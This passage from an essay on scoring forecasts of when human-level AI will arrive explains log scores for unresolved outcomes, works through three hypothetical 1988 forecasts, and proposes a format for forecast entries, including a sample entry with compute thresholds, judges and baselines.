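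The log score is the better choice for compute thresholds, where forecasters have sometimes been confident and wrong by decades. But a single 0% forecast for something that happens scores minus infinity, so forecasters should never give 0% to anything they can imagine happening.

For a forecast of a date, the log score uses the probability density, which is the probability per year at the moment the event occurs. Human-level AI has not arrived, so its date is a censored outcome: graders know only that it lies after the day on which they do the scoring. They should then use the total probability that the forecaster gave to all later dates, including "never". In symbols, if f(t) is the density at time t and S(c) is the probability of nothing happening before time c, the score is

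ln f(t) if the event happened at t, or ln S(c) if it had not happened by c.

Leaving out unresolved forecasts would be a serious mistake. Graders in 2026 would not penalize anyone who had confidently predicted human-level AI for 2010, or credit anyone who had said it would take longer. Graders should also set the scoring dates in advance, so that nobody can pick a date that suits them.

### Three forecasts from 1988

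Suppose three people forecast, at the start of 1988, when human-level AI will arrive. One gives a normal distribution centred on 2010 with a standard deviation of 3 years. Another considers every date from 2010 to 2030 equally likely and rules out all others. The third gives an exponential distribution with a mean wait of 50 years, so the chance of arrival in the coming year is always about 2%.

By the start of 2026, the forecast event had not happened. That date is 5.3 standard deviations after 2010, so the normal forecast assigned a probability of only 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ to a wait this long. The uniform forecast assigned 0.2, since four of its twenty years remained. The exponential forecast assigned e^(−38/50), or about 0.47.

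Suppose that human-level AI arrives at the start of 2028. The uniform forecast has a density of 1/20, or 0.05 per year, at that date. The exponential forecast has a density of (1/50) × e^(−40/50), or about 0.009, and the normal forecast has a density of about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

| Forecast made in 1988 | Log score if nothing has happened by 2026 | Log score if AI arrives in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 2010 ± 3 years | −16.8 | −20.0 |
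| Uniform, 2010 to 2030 | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| Exponential, mean of 50 years | −0.8 | −4.7 |

The exponential forecast scores better in 2026, but the uniform one will score better if human-level AI arrives in 2028. In 2026, the forecasts can be scored only on the fact that human-level AI has not yet arrived. The exponential forecast gave that outcome more than twice the probability that the uniform one did, because it put a lot of probability on dates after 2038, 2058 or even later. The uniform forecast put most of its probability on years that passed without human-level AI.

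But the uniform forecast also put all its remaining probability on the next four years. For someone who still accepted it in 2026, that meant 25% per year until 2030, compared with still about 2% per year under the exponential forecast. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the uniform forecast gains 2.6 points on the exponential one, which more than makes up for the roughly 0.8 points it was behind.

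A score for a censored outcome is therefore provisional. In 2026 it is good evidence against the normal forecast, which has fallen about 16 points behind the exponential one. But it provides little evidence about which of the other two forecasters understood AI better.

The uniform forecast's score of −1.6 comes from a probability and its score of −3.0 from a probability per year, so the drop does not mean that the forecast got worse. Graders can compare forecasts within a column but not across columns. Measuring time in months instead of years would lower every score in the last column by 2.5 and leave the gaps between them unchanged.

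The normal forecast fails mainly because it is too narrow. With the same centre but a standard deviation of 10 years, it would score −2.9 in 2026 and −4.8 for an arrival in 2028, almost as good as the exponential forecast. The uniform forecast scores minus infinity if human-level AI has not arrived by the start of 2030. Moving 10% of its probability to later dates would raise that score to −2.3, and would lower its score for an arrival in 2028 by only 0.1 points.

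The Brier score needs a yes-or-no question, and the choice of question can change the result completely. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2028. The normal forecast, which pointed to 2010, scores 1, the worst possible, on "human-level AI will arrive before 2026" but a perfect 0 on "human-level AI will arrive before 2030". Anyone who uses Brier scores for dates should ask about many years and average the scores.

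### What a forecaster should write down

A forecaster should give separate probabilities for the hardware, the requirement and the lag, because someone can be good at forecasting one and poor at another. The requirement is the hardest to score, since nobody can observe the smallest amount of computation that would have been enough. Graders can instead use the computation that went into training the first system that meets the definition. Less might have been enough, but they can at least estimate what that system used.

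The entry also has to name a machine and a way of measuring its speed. Supercomputers passed Kurzweil's threshold of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2013 on one standard test and in 2026 on another. A forecast for $1,000 of hardware should state whether that is the price the public would pay, whether it includes memory, and how many bits each number in the calculations has.

The entry should next give the probabilities that the capability will arrive within 5, 10 and 20 years of the crossing. These probabilities fix in advance how strongly a decade without success should count as evidence. If a forecaster gives 50% for 5 years and 70% for 10, then after five years without success, the chance for the next five is 40% (20 ÷ 50). Anyone can do this calculation, so the forecaster cannot quietly switch to a more convenient number later. The entry also needs a probability that the capability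 will arrive before the crossing, a possibility most early forecasters ignored.

Someone other than the forecaster should decide whether the capability has arrived, using a definition that will still be usable in a few years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could persuade people. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its list of rated risks, so the question had no answer. A forecaster who relies on a company's rating, or on any benchmark, should name a substitute in case it disappears.

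The tournament dealt with defining AGI by asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. This gives a clear answer, but it depends on one man, who could change his standards or decline to comment. A panel of three with named replacements would be safer. The panel should also have written rules, or its members may disagree for the same reasons Armstrong's volunteers did.

Forecasters should keep old versions of their forecasts public and unchanged. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a set of predictions on 1 January 2018 to counter what he saw as excessive optimism about AI and other technologies. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), he renewed his promise to review them in their original form every New Year's Day for 32 years. A long series of such reviews also lets graders see whether a sceptic revises too slowly.

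Forecasters should log each revision on its own line, with the date, the old and new numbers, the evidence, and whether the target has changed. The tests for ad hoc revision are much easier to apply to this log than to a forecaster's memory. It also helps to write down some of the reasons for revising in advance. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and lists beforehand what evidence would reverse each verdict. So far it rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

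Finally, graders should compare every forecast with a simple baseline. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of its tournament's 172 questions, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, but an elaborate model should still beat them. The median forecast across all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

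The natural baseline for hardware forecasts is the existing trend in price or speed, and for the lag it could be Laplace's rule of succession. The published result should be the forecaster's log score minus the baseline's, which is positive only if the forecaster outperformed the baseline.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP, which no known training run has reached. The probabilities are invented to show the format, but the hardware dates are based on real figures. GPT-4.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2025, and growth of 3.6-fold a year from there would reach 10²⁸ in autumn 2028. But the AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026 was that no company had yet done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. If that was still true at the end of 2026, growth at the same rate from then would reach 10²⁸ in mid-2030.

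| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1, December 2026 |
| Crossing | One model's training uses 10²⁸ FLOP, counting every stage of training and operations at any precision, with no adjustment for better algorithms |
| Source | Epoch AI's central estimate; if Epoch AI stops publishing one, the median of three outside estimates |
| Hardware | 15% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029, 85% by the end of 2033 |
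| Capability | Without human help and at no more than a human's cost, an AI system meets 95% of the requirements in 200 unpublished assignments from 20 kinds of remote work |
| Judges | Three people from outside AI companies, named now along with their replacements; two must agree |
| Capability before the crossing | 25% |
| Lag, if the capability has not arrived by the crossing | 50% within 5 years, 70% within 10, 85% within 20 |
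| Training computation of the first system to pass | Under 10²⁸ FLOP: 35%; 10²⁸ to 10³⁰: 40%; more than 10³⁰, or no system ever passes: 25% |
| Baseline for the hardware | A normal distribution centred on autumn 2028, with a standard deviation of 2 years |
| Baseline for the lag | Laplace's rule, counted from 1956 |
| Checks by the end of 2027 | METR's 50% task length exceeds 160 hours: 70%; a model meets 90% of the requirements in Epoch AI's tests on its employees' tasks: 45% |
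| Reasons to revise | Either check fails; the largest run stops growing for two years; a much smaller model passes the capability test |

Suppose the crossing comes in 2029 and the capability has not yet arrived. Laplace's rule would give a 6% chance that it arrives within 5 years, 12% within 10 and 21% within 20. If five years pass without success, the entry scores −0.7 on the lag and the baseline scores −0.07. If the capability arrives within those five years, the entry again scores −0.7, but the baseline scores −2.8. Relative to the baseline, the forecaster has risked losing about 0.6 points for the chance to gain about 2.1, which is a real commitment to the idea that computing power matters.

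The 35% for a training run under 10²⁸ FLOP is deliberately higher than the 25% for success before the crossing. Even after someone has done a larger run, the first system to pass could be a smaller one with better algorithms.

The checks for 2027 use existing measurements. At its recent growth rate, METR's figure of 27 hours would reach about 330 hours by the end of 2027, and the entry sets its mark at roughly half that. A miss would suggest that progress had slowed well before anyone could judge the main forecast.

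### Can one event tell us anything?

Human-level AI will arrive only once, so nobody can check whether a forecaster's 70% claims about it come true 70% of the time. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a good Brier score requires calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Resolution is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Both are measured across many forecasts, so one arrival date is not enough to measure either.

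A single outcome can still count heavily against an overconfident forecast. By the start of 2026, the long wait had favoured the exponential forecast over the normal one by a factor of about ten million, but over the uniform one by a factor of only 2.3, which is weak evidence.

Smaller forecasts can supply more evidence, and their quick results can help forecasters learn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

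The number of questions can be misleading, though. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* imagined a thousand predictions about computer performance, one for each consecutive minute, which would nearly all succeed or fail together. Graders should therefore treat predictions that depend on the same trend as roughly one piece of evidence.

Short-term skill also does not identify the people with the best long-term views. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025, and those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

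The same survey suggests that this is partly because people can predict test scores well and still misjudge what those scores will mean for the world. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was a score of 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. But the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Short-term questions are most useful for correcting particular inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, and for identifying overconfident forecasters. They are much less useful for judging whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

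### When the definition moves

A harder objection is that human-level AI has no agreed definition, and its meaning shifts as machines improve. The tournament's results suggest how much the definition matters. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, its superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, meaning a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%.

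The wording alone therefore changed the probability more than tenfold. Part of the difference may be due to confusion. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters gave growth of that size a 3% chance by 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave it by 2070. People who answered both questions consistently could not have given the later date a lower probability.

This is a strong reason to settle the definition when making the forecast, but not to stop scoring forecasts. Without a fixed definition, a forecaster can change the target and call it a change of date. A fixed definition can still prove to be a poor measure of human-level AI. For example, an AI system might meet 95% of the requirements in the sample entry's 200 assignments and still fail at jobs that depend on remembering a client for months. The judges should then record that the system passed, even if none of them would call it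 human-level.

The forecaster can respond by opening a new entry with a stricter definition and fresh probabilities. It is even better to start with two or three definitions of different difficulty, as Legg did when he gave separate dates for typical human abilities and for the full range of human thought. If the easier definition is met on time and the harder one is not, both results stay on the record, and nobody has to decide afterwards which one the forecaster meant.
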